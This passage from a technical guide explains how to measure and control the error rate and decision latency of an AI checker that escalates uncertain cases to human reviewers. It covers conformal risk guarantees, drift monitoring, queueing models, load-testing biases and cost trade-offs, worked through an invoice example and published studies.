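where α is the target and the same condition holds at every higher threshold. Suppose the invoice company sets α at 10% and uses all 1,000 invoices. Acting at 0.85 and above gives 81/1,001, or 8.1%, which passes. Including the invoices at 0.75 gives 14.1%, which fails. The checker therefore acts on 600 invoices with a 10% guarantee, yet its accepted-set error is 13.3%. The guarantee covers the share of *all* invoices on which it acts wrongly, and escalated invoices count as harmless. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) uses this share to measure how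 much each stage in a chain of models adds to the total error.

Accepted-set error is harder to control because it can rise as the threshold rises. If a higher threshold removes ten correct decisions and no wrong ones, the share of errors among the remaining decisions goes up. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) addresses this with an approximation for large samples.

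#### Errors among accepted cases

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a method for the accepted-set error itself. It starts at the strictest threshold and computes an upper limit on the error there:

measured error + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of accepted cases and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the limit is below the target, it moves to the next lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If the calibration cases are independent draws from the same source as future cases, the probability that the true accepted-set error exceeds the target is at most δ.

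With δ at 10%, the invoice checker's limit is 16.1% when it acts on the 400 invoices at 0.95 and 18.3% when it acts on 600. The company could therefore promise an accepted-set error below 20% at 60% coverage, but it could not promise 15% at any coverage, even though it measured 13.3%. An exact binomial limit is tighter, at about 12.2% and 15.3%, so with it the company could promise 15% when the checker acts on the 400 invoices.

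Such guarantees hold with high probability for the threshold a company has chosen. *LEC* (2025) argues that they are often too cautious and instead controls the error in expectation. This usually allows more coverage, but the error among accepted cases at any one company's threshold can exceed the target even when the method works as intended.

The confidence score must be fixed before the calibration cases come in. Kotte proves that the guarantee still holds when the correction is fitted on separate data. The Laya threshold would not have had this guarantee even with an upper limit, because the correction had already been fitted on the same answers.

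There is also a minimum amount of escalation that no method can avoid. If the system's overall error rate is μ and the target for accepted cases is α, it must escalate at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its cases. The formula assumes a perfect ranking, in which every escalated case is a mistake. For the invoices, with μ at 22% and α at 10%, the minimum is 13.3%. The actual checker has to escalate 60% to reach a measured 10%, because its ranking is far from perfect.

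This limit explains much of what Kotte found in tests on six open models and eight datasets. The best method could guarantee the target error rate in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. Most of the models' error rates were far above the targets, which ranged up to 20%. All 80 guarantees held on the test cases. The preprint has a single author, and the models it tested are small or old by current standards.

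#### Errors in the final decisions

A system that learns from its reviewers keeps changing, and each change can invalidate the threshold. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that learns from past human decisions to correct both the AI's answers and its confidence. The method then recalibrates the threshold, weighting past cases to account for how the system selected them for review.

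They prove that at every step, the probability that the final decision is wrong is at most the target, whether the AI or the person made it. The proof assumes that cases are independent draws from one source, that there are only two possible answers and that the reviewer is always right.

This guarantee, too, limits the error rate across all cases. In a test on robot instructions with a 5% target, 4.76% of final decisions were wrong and people handled 50.8% of cases. All the errors were in the 49.2% of cases the AI decided, so its accepted-set error was about 9.7%. The guarantee also doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. If the invoice checker acts on 600 of 1,000 invoices and the clerk is right on 90% of the rest, 12% of final decisions are wrong, compared with 8% if the clerk makes no mistakes.

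The method greatly reduced human work in the experiments. On videos of workplace hazards, with a target error rate of 5%, it sent 21.7% of cases to people, compared with 57.1% for a fixed calibrated threshold. But the tested system used several approximations that the main proof does not cover. A few average error rates were slightly above the target, such as 5.31% for one hate-speech detector against a 5% target.

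Error rates can also exceed the target in some groups even when the overall guarantee holds. In a driving test with a 5% target, the fixed calibrated threshold gave error rates above 5% in two of six groups of traffic scenarios, while the adaptive method kept them below 5% in all six. The proof does not guarantee that result for any particular group.

### Drift

All these corrections and thresholds assume that future cases resemble past ones. New suppliers, a different invoice layout or an update to the underlying model can break that assumption. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data but does not claim a conformal guarantee, partly because cases may change.

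Kotte tested abrupt change by choosing thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The error rate among accepted cases exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after every case also failed in 14. The models were wrong on 40% to 84% of cases in the new datasets, so meeting the target would have required escalating at least a third of cases even with a perfect ranking. In a simulation of gradual change, a fixed threshold failed in 15 of 25 settings and the adjusting method failed in one. The printed formula for the adjustment lowers the threshold after a run of mistakes, which would let more cases through, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

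Nandakishore tried the Laya model on a different task, checking 120 claims against 24 documents he had written. Its accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 85.8% on the yes-or-no questions in the original test. No candidate threshold brought the error down to 10% while leaving any cases for the model to act on.

#### What to monitor

The confidence scores and the escalation rate are available immediately and need no audit. If the invoice company processes 1,000 invoices a week and normally escalates 40%, a rate of 45% in one week is more than three standard deviations above normal. But a stable rate is weak evidence that accuracy is stable. When Nandakishore removed the message thread from the customer-service cases, the Laya model's accuracy fell from 80% to 33%, while its mean confidence fell by only 0.11.

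The clerk's decisions show how often the checker would have been right on escalated invoices. This is usually 65%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at 400 invoices a week. To find mistakes made at high confidence, the company needs the one-in-ten spot check described earlier, which covers 60 invoices a week and normally finds about 8 mistakes. If the error rate doubles, it will find about 16, an increase the company would notice immediately. A rise from 13.3% to 18.3% is much harder to detect. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 310 checked invoices, or five weeks of checks, if the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

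Both sources of answers are necessary. Kotte proves that if a system receives outcomes only for the cases it acts on, no method that continues to act can guarantee the error rate on those cases under arbitrary change. A monitor that received the outcome of every case, and escalated whenever it could not certify the error rate, kept that rate within the target in all 16 transfers.

#### When to refit

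The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake, or the clerk's accuracy | Recalculate the threshold and keep the correction |
| Model version, prompt or source of confidence | Refit the correction and threshold, and test again before the new version acts |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy beyond chance variation | Refit both on recent cases |
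| Confidence no longer separates right from wrong decisions | Escalate more cases and replace the score or the model |

The company should check the signed gap separately for important groups, such as new suppliers, because a change in the mix of invoices can alter the overall gap even if nothing has changed within any group. Refitting after every small change in the gap would mostly be a response to chance variation, especially with 60 spot checks a week. The company can raise the threshold while it collects enough recent invoices for a refit, provided that higher-confidence decisions are still right more often. The final test after the refit also needs new invoices, since the old test set comes from before the change.

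## Measuring decision latency

At a cost ratio of 6, correcting the invoice checker's confidence raises the number of escalations from 400 to 600 per 1,000 invoices. That calculation assumes every escalation costs the same, but a clerk with 600 invoices to check may take much longer to reach each one. The company therefore needs to measure how decision latency changes with the number of escalations.

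### Where the clock starts and stops

The clock starts when an invoice reaches the company and stops when the system records a decision that nobody still has to confirm. The time in between has four parts:

- network and software delay, including any retries;
- model computation;
- waiting for a reviewer, from the escalation until the clerk opens the invoice;
- review, from then until the clerk decides.

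When the checker acts without the clerk, the wait for the clerk and the clerk's decision time are both zero. To measure each part of the latency separately, we need a log of when the invoice arrived, when the computation started and ended, when the clerk opened the invoice and when the clerk decided. If the clerk asks the supplier for a new scan, that wait counts toward the latency, but it makes sense to record it separately.

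Hospital studies show that measured latency depends heavily on when timing starts. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore report on 1,054 chest X-rays without AI. The median time from opening an X-ray to finalising the report was 2 minutes. The mean time from the start of the reporting session to the final report was 876 minutes, nearly all of which was waiting. After a four-week break, the radiologists reported on the same X-rays with an AI tool that sorted the worklist and helped write the reports. The two figures fell to 32 seconds and 82 minutes.

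Even the longer measure started with the reporting session, not when the hospital took the X-ray, so Sridharan and colleagues warn against reading it as a patient's waiting time. Other studies time only the reading. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, found that few studies measured reporting time and that they defined it inconsistently. With AI support, reporting time fell from 170 to 66 seconds in one study, barely changed in a second and rose from 4.0 to 4.7 minutes in a third. Figures like these can help estimate the review part of decision latency, but they don't include the wait before it.

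### Timing the software

Software times also depend on the test conditions. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* timed the Laya model on an otherwise idle laptop, one case at a time and without a network. It timed the model again while the same laptop was training another model. The study also quotes a test of JEV, a commercial service that returns a decision with probabilities and no text. The maintainers of the Laya test data ran that test over the internet, one request at a time. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) timed the same version of JEV on 120 single questions.

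| Test | What each timing covers | Median | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, machine otherwise idle | Five decisions, no network | 95.9 ms | 195.4 ms (99th percentile) |
| Laya, machine shared | Five decisions, no network | 204 ms | not given |
| JEV, data maintainers | One five-decision case, with network | 710 ms | not given |
| JEV, Li and colleagues | One decision, with network | 150 ms | 240 ms (95th percentile) |

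A typical case on the shared machine took longer than 99% of cases on the idle one. The study sets the shared-machine figure aside, which is reasonable for describing the model itself. But a company whose server also does other work needs to measure latency under that load. *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (2026) reduces such interference by using dedicated hardware where possible, testing at the same time of day and repeating the runs.

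The two JEV medians differ by a factor of almost five, and a case has five questions. If the maintainers sent the questions one after another, 710 milliseconds per case would be 142 per question, and the tests would roughly agree. However, JEV can also answer several questions in one request, and it is unclear from the description of the test which method they used. Li and colleagues explain more fully what they timed. Their measurements include network time, the provider's processing and any retries, but not the deliberate pauses between requests. They also discarded the timings from their main experiments because the program that logged costs had slowed down the client.

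#### Decisions, cases and throughput

Dividing Laya's median by five gives 19 milliseconds per decision, but no user gets an answer that quickly, because the model returns all five together. The gap between time per decision and time per case grows much larger when some decisions go to a person. At a threshold of 0.80, the Laya model accepted just over half of its decisions but all five in only 11 of 200 cases. The median decision would therefore take milliseconds, but the median case would have to wait for a reviewer. Time per case is the relevant measure if the business needs all five answers before it can proceed.

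*Throughput*, the number of cases completed per hour, is different from latency. A checker that takes 2 seconds per invoice and handles one at a time has a throughput of 1,800 an hour, but if 1,000 invoices arrive in a single upload, the last one waits 33 minutes. Processing cases in batches often raises throughput but increases latency. On the laptop in the Laya study, batching lowered throughput, from 51.9 decisions a second with a batch size of 1 to 38.7 with a batch size of 64. At the lower rate, 64 five-decision cases take about 8 seconds, and every case waits that long if the program returns results only when the batch is complete.

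### The queue for the reviewer

Suppose 100 invoices arrive each hour and the checker takes 2 seconds on each. With a threshold of 0.80, it escalates 40 an hour, and the clerks together can review 46 an hour. A queue still builds up at times, even though the clerks are idle at others, because escalations arrive irregularly and some reviews take longer than others.

The simplest model treats the clerks as one reviewer with a single queue. Let λ be the average number of escalations per hour, μ the number the reviewer can complete per hour, L the average number of invoices in the queue or under review, and W the average time an invoice spends there. If arrivals are random and review times follow an exponential distribution, a new invoice finds L others ahead of it on average. Each of those takes 1/μ hours on average, and so does the new invoice, which gives

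W = (L + 1)/μ.

The average number present also equals the arrival rate times the average stay, a general rule known as Little's law, so L = λW. Substituting this and solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ).

For the invoices, W = 1/(46 − 40) hour, or 10 minutes. The review itself takes 78 seconds on average, and the remaining 8.7 minutes are waiting time. The mean latency over all invoices is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (2 + 600) = 242 seconds,

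but the median is 2 seconds, because the checker decides 60% of the invoices by itself.

| Escalations per hour | Mean time in queue and review | Mean number of invoices there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (threshold 0.70) | 2.3 minutes | 0.8 |
| 40 (threshold 0.80) | 10 minutes | 6.7 |
| 45 | 1 hour | 45 |
| 60 (threshold 0.90) | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Increasing escalations from 40 to 45 an hour, or by one eighth, makes the stay six times as long. Throughput is 100 invoices an hour in both cases, so a company that monitored only throughput would not notice the longer stay. At 60 escalations an hour, the backlog grows by 14 invoices an hour and reaches about 112 by the end of an eight-hour day, which is almost two and a half hours of work.

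The corrected checker therefore needs reviewers who can handle more than 60 invoices an hour. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, concludes from the same kind of model that an escalation rule must depend on staffing.

#### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes that:

- escalations arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate;
- review times are exponentially distributed, so most are short and a few are very long;
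- the clerks take invoices in order of arrival, never stop work and do not speed up when the queue is long;
- the system has run long enough for the averages to settle.

Treating several clerks as one fast reviewer makes only a modest difference here. With four clerks who each complete 11.5 reviews an hour, the standard formula for several servers gives a mean of 12.5 minutes instead of 10. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) and *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) both model human experts as a single queue that several people share.

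Variation in review times matters more. With one reviewer, the mean wait is proportional to 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. In the exponential model, c is 1. If every review took exactly 78 seconds, c would be 0 and the mean time in queue and review would fall to 5.7 minutes. If a few very difficult invoices raised c to 2, the mean time would rise to 23 minutes. The company can calculate c from its log.

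The capacity of 46 an hour also has to be measured on escalated invoices, which may take longer than average. *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026) describes this effect, called "latency drag", in systems that put a fast model in front of a slower one. When the fast model was less confident, the slower model also tended to take longer, so the time savings were smaller than expected. If the harder invoices cut the clerks' capacity from 46 to 42 an hour, the mean time in queue and review would triple to 30 minutes.

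Clerks may also change how they work when they fall behind. In the theoretical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every extra minute of review delays every waiting task, and reviewers respond to congestion by becoming more selective about which AI outputs they check. If clerks do the same, the formula would overestimate the wait, but the quality of review could also change.

The one-hour figure at 45 escalations is a long-run average, which the queue approaches very slowly. A company that starts each morning with an empty queue would see a much lower average over one day. Carrying over the previous day's backlog would raise the average.

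Queueing models have had some success in practice despite these simplifications. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) found that the time hospitals saved by using AI to reorder the reading queue depended on how the radiologists worked, and that the savings agreed with a simulation based on arrival rates, reading times and staffing.

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the mathematics for such priority queues. In the invoice example, suppose 10 of the 40 escalations an hour are urgent and the clerk takes them first, without interrupting a review in progress. Urgent invoices then take 2.8 minutes on average and the others take 12.4. The overall mean is still 10 minutes, so the company has to time the two groups separately to see any effect.

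### Percentiles

A *percentile* gives the time within which a stated share of cases finish. The 95th percentile is the time that 95% of cases do not exceed. If the assumptions hold, the time an invoice spends in the queue and review is itself exponentially distributed, which gives these results for 40 escalations an hour:

| | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
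| Acted on | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Escalated | 10 min | 7 min | 30 min | 46 min |
| All invoices | 4 min | 2 s | 21 min | 37 min |

The first two rows are more useful than the third. A supplier whose invoice went to a clerk cannot judge the likely wait from an overall median of 2 seconds. The overall figures also change with the share of escalations, even if neither group becomes faster or slower.

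A live test by Li and colleagues shows the same problem in a system that escalates to a stronger model instead of a person. JEV judged 510 pairs of answers and passed 46.5% of them to GPT-6. Accepted pairs took 0.18 seconds, while escalated pairs took 2.50 seconds because they had to wait for both models. The overall median was 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for GPT-6 alone, but the 95th percentile was only slightly lower, at 4.26 seconds compared with 4.49. In a later test on harder material, JEV escalated 74% of pairs. Because more than half the pairs now went to the slower model, the overall median was 1.87 seconds, close to the 1.91 for GPT-6 alone.

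Percentiles, unlike means, do not add up across the parts of a process. In the invoice model, the median wait is 5.5 minutes and the median review is 0.9 minutes. These sum to 6.4 minutes, but the median total time is 6.9. The tester therefore has to compute percentiles of total time from each case's total. High percentiles also depend on very few observations. Laya's 99th percentile depends on the slowest four of 397 cases, and JEV's 95th percentile on the slowest six of 120. Percentiles for human queues are even more uncertain, because invoices that arrive close together wait behind the same backlog. A bootstrap interval should therefore resample whole days instead of single invoices.

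### Timeouts and unfinished cases

Cases that take too long can easily be left out of the results. If the company discarded every escalated invoice that spent more than 30 minutes in the queue and review, it would lose about 5% of them, and the mean would fall from 10 minutes to 8.4. The tester should report how many cases exceeded the limit. If the software retries a failed request, the clock should keep running from the first attempt. Li and colleagues timed retries this way, and one model's 95th-percentile latency reached 23.2 seconds, partly because its provider limited how many requests it accepted.

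Some systems make a decision automatically when nobody responds in time. *SARC* requires a default refusal if no operator can handle an escalation while the action could still be undone without compounding cost. This refusal ends the latency measurement without anyone reviewing the case, so a report should count such cases separately from those a person decided.

Latency results should also include delays caused by system failures. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran an AI model alongside normal work in a Taipei emergency department. The model took a median of 10.6 seconds per image, while the radiologists' reports took 3.3 hours. Doctors did not see the AI's results, so the comparison does not show that patients would have been diagnosed sooner. It also leaves out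 a 14-day hardware failure. The timings cover 19,641 of 23,251 examinations, and the missing 3,610 are about the number expected in two weeks. If those images had waited for the repair, the median would still have been below 14 seconds, but about one image in ten would have waited five days or more.

Cases that are still open when a test ends need a different treatment. Their latency is unknown, but it is at least as long as the time they have been open. Statisticians call such observations *censored*, and the usual way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical research. Suppose a test follows five escalated invoices. The clerk finishes three of them after 4, 7 and 12 minutes, and the other two have been open for 9 and 15 minutes when the test ends. The estimator works through the finishing times in order:

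1. At 4 minutes, one of five open invoices finishes, so an estimated 80% take longer than that.
2. At 7 minutes, one of the remaining four finishes, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
3. At 12 minutes, only two invoices are still under observation, because the test followed one of the others for just 9 minutes. One of the two finishes, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The share of invoices still open first falls below half at 12 minutes, so that is the estimated median. Dropping the two open invoices would have given a median of 7 minutes.

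The estimator assumes that the open invoices would finish at the same rate as others that had waited equally long. This assumption fails when the queue is growing, because the last arrivals face the longest waits and have the least time to finish before the test ends. At 60 escalations an hour, the company receives 480 in an eight-hour day and has about 112 still open at the end. If arrivals and reviews were perfectly even, the finished invoices would have taken a little under an hour on average. If the clerks stayed to finish the rest, the average for all 480 would be almost an hour and a quarter. The safest procedure is to stop adding new cases to the sample at a fixed time and follow those already in it until they close.

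### Load tests that hide the wait

To measure latency before a system goes into use, testers usually have a program send it artificial cases. In a *closed-loop* test, the program waits for an answer before it sends the next case. In an *open-loop* test, it sends cases on a schedule, regardless of how long the answers take.

If the company tested its reviewer with a closed loop of one invoice at a time, no invoice would queue, so the measured time would be 78 seconds whether the real arrival rate was 40, 45 or 60 an hour. The test would correctly measure the capacity of 46 an hour but miss the wait. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes the same bias for language model servers, where an overloaded system automatically receives less work, so its slowest times look acceptable. The Laya timings and the 710-millisecond JEV figure come from tests with one case or request at a time, so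 they also exclude any time spent queueing. According to *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (2026), allowing a fixed number of simultaneous requests still caps the arrival rate and hides the delays that occur under real traffic.

A brief stall can distort the results in the same way. Suppose a program is meant to send an invoice every 10 seconds but waits for each answer before sending the next, and the checker freezes for 5 minutes. The program records only one slow case. In real use, about 30 invoices would have arrived during the freeze and waited two and a half minutes on average. Engineers call this error *coordinated omission*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends measuring each latency from the moment the program should have sent the case.

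Latencies at the start of a test are also unrepresentative, and may be too high or too low. Software can be slow until it has loaded its data and opened its connections, which is why the Laya study discarded its first three cases. A queue that starts empty makes the first cases look too fast. The tester can exclude a warm-up period from the results if the report gives its length and users never have to work with a freshly started system.

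A closed-loop test is appropriate when new cases depend on earlier answers. *LLMRunner* (2026) uses one to imitate people chatting with a language model, who read each reply and think before they write again. A clerk who asks an advisory tool about one invoice at a time behaves similarly. But suppliers do not wait for a decision on one invoice before they send the next, so the invoice checker needs an open-loop test. The company could replay the arrival times from a busy week, including the month-end rush, with clerks reviewing the escalated invoices during their normal working hours.

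## Weighing latency against correctness

Lowering the invoice checker's threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cuts the average time an escalated invoice spends in the queue and under review from 10 minutes to 2.3, but it also lets through 60 more mistakes per 1,000 invoices. To decide whether the time saved is worth the extra mistakes, the company needs a measure that covers both. It can report accuracy within a deadline, plot accuracy against latency, or compute a total cost that includes a price for delay.

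### Accuracy within a deadline

Accuracy within a deadline is the share of all cases that have a correct decision by a set time. A late decision counts as a failure even if it is right. The table applies the measure to four versions of the checker, using the previous section's queue model and a clerk who is always right.

| Escalated per 1,000 | Correct within 1 minute | Correct within 10 minutes | Correct within 30 minutes |
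|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| 100 | 765 | 820 | 820 |
| 200 | 730 | 857 | 860 |
| 400 | 558 | 773 | 900 |

The best policy depends on the deadline. With one minute, the checker should decide everything itself. With 10 minutes it should escalate 200 invoices, and with 30 minutes it should escalate 400. Escalating 400 becomes better than escalating 200 at about 19 minutes. A tester should therefore report results for several deadlines, unless the business sets one, as when a shop's terminal abandons a card payment after a few seconds.

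This measure treats a wrong decision and a late one as equally bad. With a 10-minute deadline, escalating 400 invoices gives 773 correct decisions in time, 80 wrong ones and 147 late ones. Escalating none gives 780 correct and 220 wrong. The second policy scores slightly higher although it makes almost three times as many mistakes. Reporting the correct, wrong and late shares separately avoids this problem.

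### Curves of accuracy against latency

A tester can compare policies without setting a deadline by plotting each one as a point, with latency on one axis and accuracy on the other. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of points for which no other point is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

The four invoice policies have mean latencies of 2, 12, 30 and 242 seconds over all invoices, and their final decisions are correct 78%, 82%, 86% and 92% of the time. All four are on the frontier, so the frontier does not show which one to use. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) makes the same objection to frontiers in general, since a frontier cannot rank a cheap, error-prone model against an expensive, accurate one.

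A frontier can still rule out poor choices. Li and colleagues compared 13 hosted models on judging which of two answers is better. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, a test of objective correctness, only three models were on the frontier: JEV (78.6% accuracy, 0.15 seconds), GPT-5.4 (90.9%, 1.44 seconds) and GPT-5.6 Sol (93.1%, 1.74 seconds). GPT-6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy but took 1.89 seconds and cost twice as much. The times are medians from only 120 judgments per model, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

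Changing the latency statistic can change the frontier. The median latency is 2 seconds under all four invoice policies, so on a plot of medians, escalating 400 invoices would beat the other three policies and appear to add no delay.

### Why a single ratio misleads

Dividing accuracy by latency gives correct answers per minute, but a fast system can score well on this measure despite making many errors. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested four models on 500 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset. All but Llama 3.1 405B are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last two columns give the total cost per question of errors, delay and model fees, with delay priced at $1 a minute.

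| Model | Error rate | Mean seconds | Correct answers per minute | Cost if an error costs $100 | Cost if an error costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | 125.9 | 0.46 | $4.91 | $2.14 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3.8% | 67.6 | 0.85 | $4.95 | $1.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | 89.7 | 0.63 | $7.37 | $1.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.6% | 12.4 | 3.4 | $30.81 | $0.52 |

Llama's ratio is about four times the next model's, although it gets almost a third of the questions wrong. Ranking Llama first is reasonable if an error costs $1, but at $100 it is by far the worst choice. The ratio is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the cost of an error. A program that guessed yes or no in a tenth of a second and was right half the time would give 300 correct answers a minute.

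Correct answers per minute is a sensible measure when errors are harmless and easy to detect. If a free, instant check catches every wrong answer and each retry independently has the same chance of success, latency divided by accuracy equals the average time to the first correct answer. Most decisions a company would escalate do not meet these conditions.

### One total cost

Zellinger and Thomson's framework in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* gives each case the cost

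C + λ_L × L + λ_E × (1 if the answer is wrong) + λ_A × (1 if the system abstains),

where C is the fee for running the model and L is the latency. The other symbols are prices. λ_E is what the organisation would pay to avoid one error, λ_L what it would pay to save one unit of time, and λ_A what it would pay to avoid one case without an answer. The best system is the one with the lowest average cost.

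The prices are the difficult part. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a diagnostic error from malpractice claims. They take an average payout of $500,000, assume one claim per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100, and count two thirds of claims as arising from real errors. The expected payout per error is then

$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333.

This estimate is rough (the paper gives it as "about $1,000") and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. An organisation that is unsure of its prices can work out which system is best across a range of them, and the same system is often best over much of that range.

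The price of delay can greatly affect which model is the better choice. On difficult MATH questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models were better once an error cost more than $0.01, if delay was free. When delay cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. (Zellinger's thesis gives the first threshold as $0.20.) They conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model available, because errors are likely to cost far more than running the model.

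A fixed price per minute has the weakness of counting only the average delay. If an invoice incurs a fee only after its due date, the company should instead put a price on the share of invoices that are late.

### The invoice example with a price for delay

Earlier sections counted each escalation as 1 unit, including any cost of delay. Suppose now that the unit covers only the clerk's work, and that each minute an invoice spends in the queue and review costs another 0.06 units. A mistake still costs 6. With 100 invoices arriving each hour and clerks who can review 46, the costs per 1,000 invoices are:

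| Escalated | Mistakes | Clerk's work | Minutes per escalated invoice | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,320 | 0 | – | 0 | 1,320 |
| 100 | 1,080 | 100 | 1.7 | 10 | 1,190 |
| 200 | 840 | 200 | 2.3 | 28 | 1,068 |
| 400 | 480 | 400 | 10 | 240 | 1,120 |
| 600 | 240 | 600 | grows without limit | grows without limit | – |

When delay was free, escalating 600 invoices was the best policy, with a cost of 840, but it sends the clerks 60 invoices an hour, which is more than they can handle. Of the policies they can keep up with, escalating 200 is the cheapest. Escalating 400 would be cheaper if delay cost less than about 0.045 units a minute.

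#### Why updating the threshold fails

The company might try to find the best policy by adding the cost of delay to the cost of an escalation and recalculating the threshold:

1. It starts by escalating 400 invoices, which take 10 minutes each. An escalation therefore costs 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 1.6.
2. The new threshold is 1 − 1.6/6 = 0.733, so the checker now acts on the invoices at 0.75 and escalates only 200.
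3. These take 2.3 minutes, so an escalation costs 1.14 and the threshold rises to 0.810.
4. The checker escalates the invoices at 0.75 again, which brings the number back to 400.

The procedure alternates between the two policies forever. Correcting the checker's confidence does not help. It lowers the invoices at 0.75 to 0.70, which is below 0.733, so the company stays at 400 escalations and never discovers that 200 would be cheaper. If it started at 200, it would jump to 600 and overload the clerks.

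The calculation goes wrong because it charges each escalation only for its own wait, although an extra invoice in the queue also delays the others. At λ escalations an hour and a capacity of μ, the average number of invoices in the queue and review is λ/(μ − λ). Differentiating with respect to λ gives the total time that one more escalation adds:

μ/(μ − λ)² = 46/(46 − 40)² ≈ 1.28 hours, or 77 minutes.

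Only 10 of these minutes are delay to the escalated invoice itself. At 40 escalations an hour, the total cost of one more is therefore about 1 + 0.06 × 77 = 5.6 units, almost as much as a mistake. Escalating an invoice at 0.75 prevents 0.3 mistakes on average, which saves only 1.8 units.

The company should instead compute the total cost of each complete policy, including policies that escalate only some of the invoices at one of the five confidence levels. If it escalated a random half of the invoices at 0.75, it would escalate 300 in total, each taking 3.75 minutes. The total cost would be about 1,028, lower than that of any policy in the table. Escalating those invoices only when the queue is short should reduce the cost further.

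Hiring more clerks also changes the answer. At double the capacity (92 reviews an hour), escalating 400 and escalating 600 would each cost about 908, excluding the extra wages.

### Fast models in front of slow ones

Many systems try to save time or money by giving each case to a fast model first and passing on only the difficult ones. The delay then depends on which cases are passed on, as well as how many.

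#### Fail Fast, or Ask

The system in *Fail Fast, or Ask* has three stages. Llama 3.1 405B answers each question and estimates the probability that its answer is true. If the estimate is high, the system returns the answer. If it is very low, the question goes straight to a human expert, which is what "fail fast" in the title refers to. Questions in between go to a reasoning model, which can answer or pass the question to the expert. The system treats the reasoning model as uncertain when its written reasoning is unusually long.

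Reasoning length was a useful signal for two of the three reasoning models. When Zellinger and Thomson sent the expert the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning, Qwen3's error rate on the remaining questions fell from about 3% to 1%. DeepSeek R1 also improved by about 2 percentage points, but OpenAI's o3 did not improve.

Adding the fast model saved less time than expected from its speed. The table covers the version in which 60% of questions never reach the reasoning model. The expected saving is based on the models' average times, assuming the reasoning model takes as long on average for the remaining 40% as for all questions.

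| Reasoning model | Accuracy without fast model | Accuracy with fast model | Expected time saved | Measured time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 91% | 46% | 37% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99% | 93% | 50% | 38% |
| OpenAI o3 | 96% | 91% | 42% | 23% |

Accuracy here covers only the questions the models answer, and is averaged over versions that send 0% to 20% of all questions to the expert. The shortfall in time saved is the "latency drag" from the previous section. Sending some of the hardest questions straight to the expert shortened the reasoning model's average time, but not enough to offset the fact that it no longer received the easy ones. For DeepSeek R1, the measured saving implies an average of about 111 seconds per question passed on to it, compared with 90 seconds across all questions.

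Using the fast model cuts DeepSeek R1's time by about 33 seconds a question and adds about five errors per 100 answers, or roughly 11 minutes saved per additional error. Ignoring the lower fees, this is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than 11 minutes of delay. The experiment assumed that the human expert answered instantly and was always right.

#### JEV-as-a-Judge

In the cascade tested by Li and colleagues, JEV escalates to GPT-6, not to a person. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6. The two models were equally accurate (92.5%) on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a set of ordinary preference judgments. On JudgeBench, JEV was 14.6 percentage points less accurate. It did well when the answer could be read directly from the text but poorly when the answer required reasoning, as in logic puzzles, where it trailed by 28 points.

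GPT-6 was more accurate than JEV mainly on items where JEV's confidence was low. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 75.0%. Li and colleagues fixed the escalation threshold in advance and tested the cascade on 1,610 new pairs. The cascade escalated 31% of them to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's fee. This suggests that GPT-6's fee for an escalated pair was about 1.3 times the average, which would be the monetary counterpart of latency drag.

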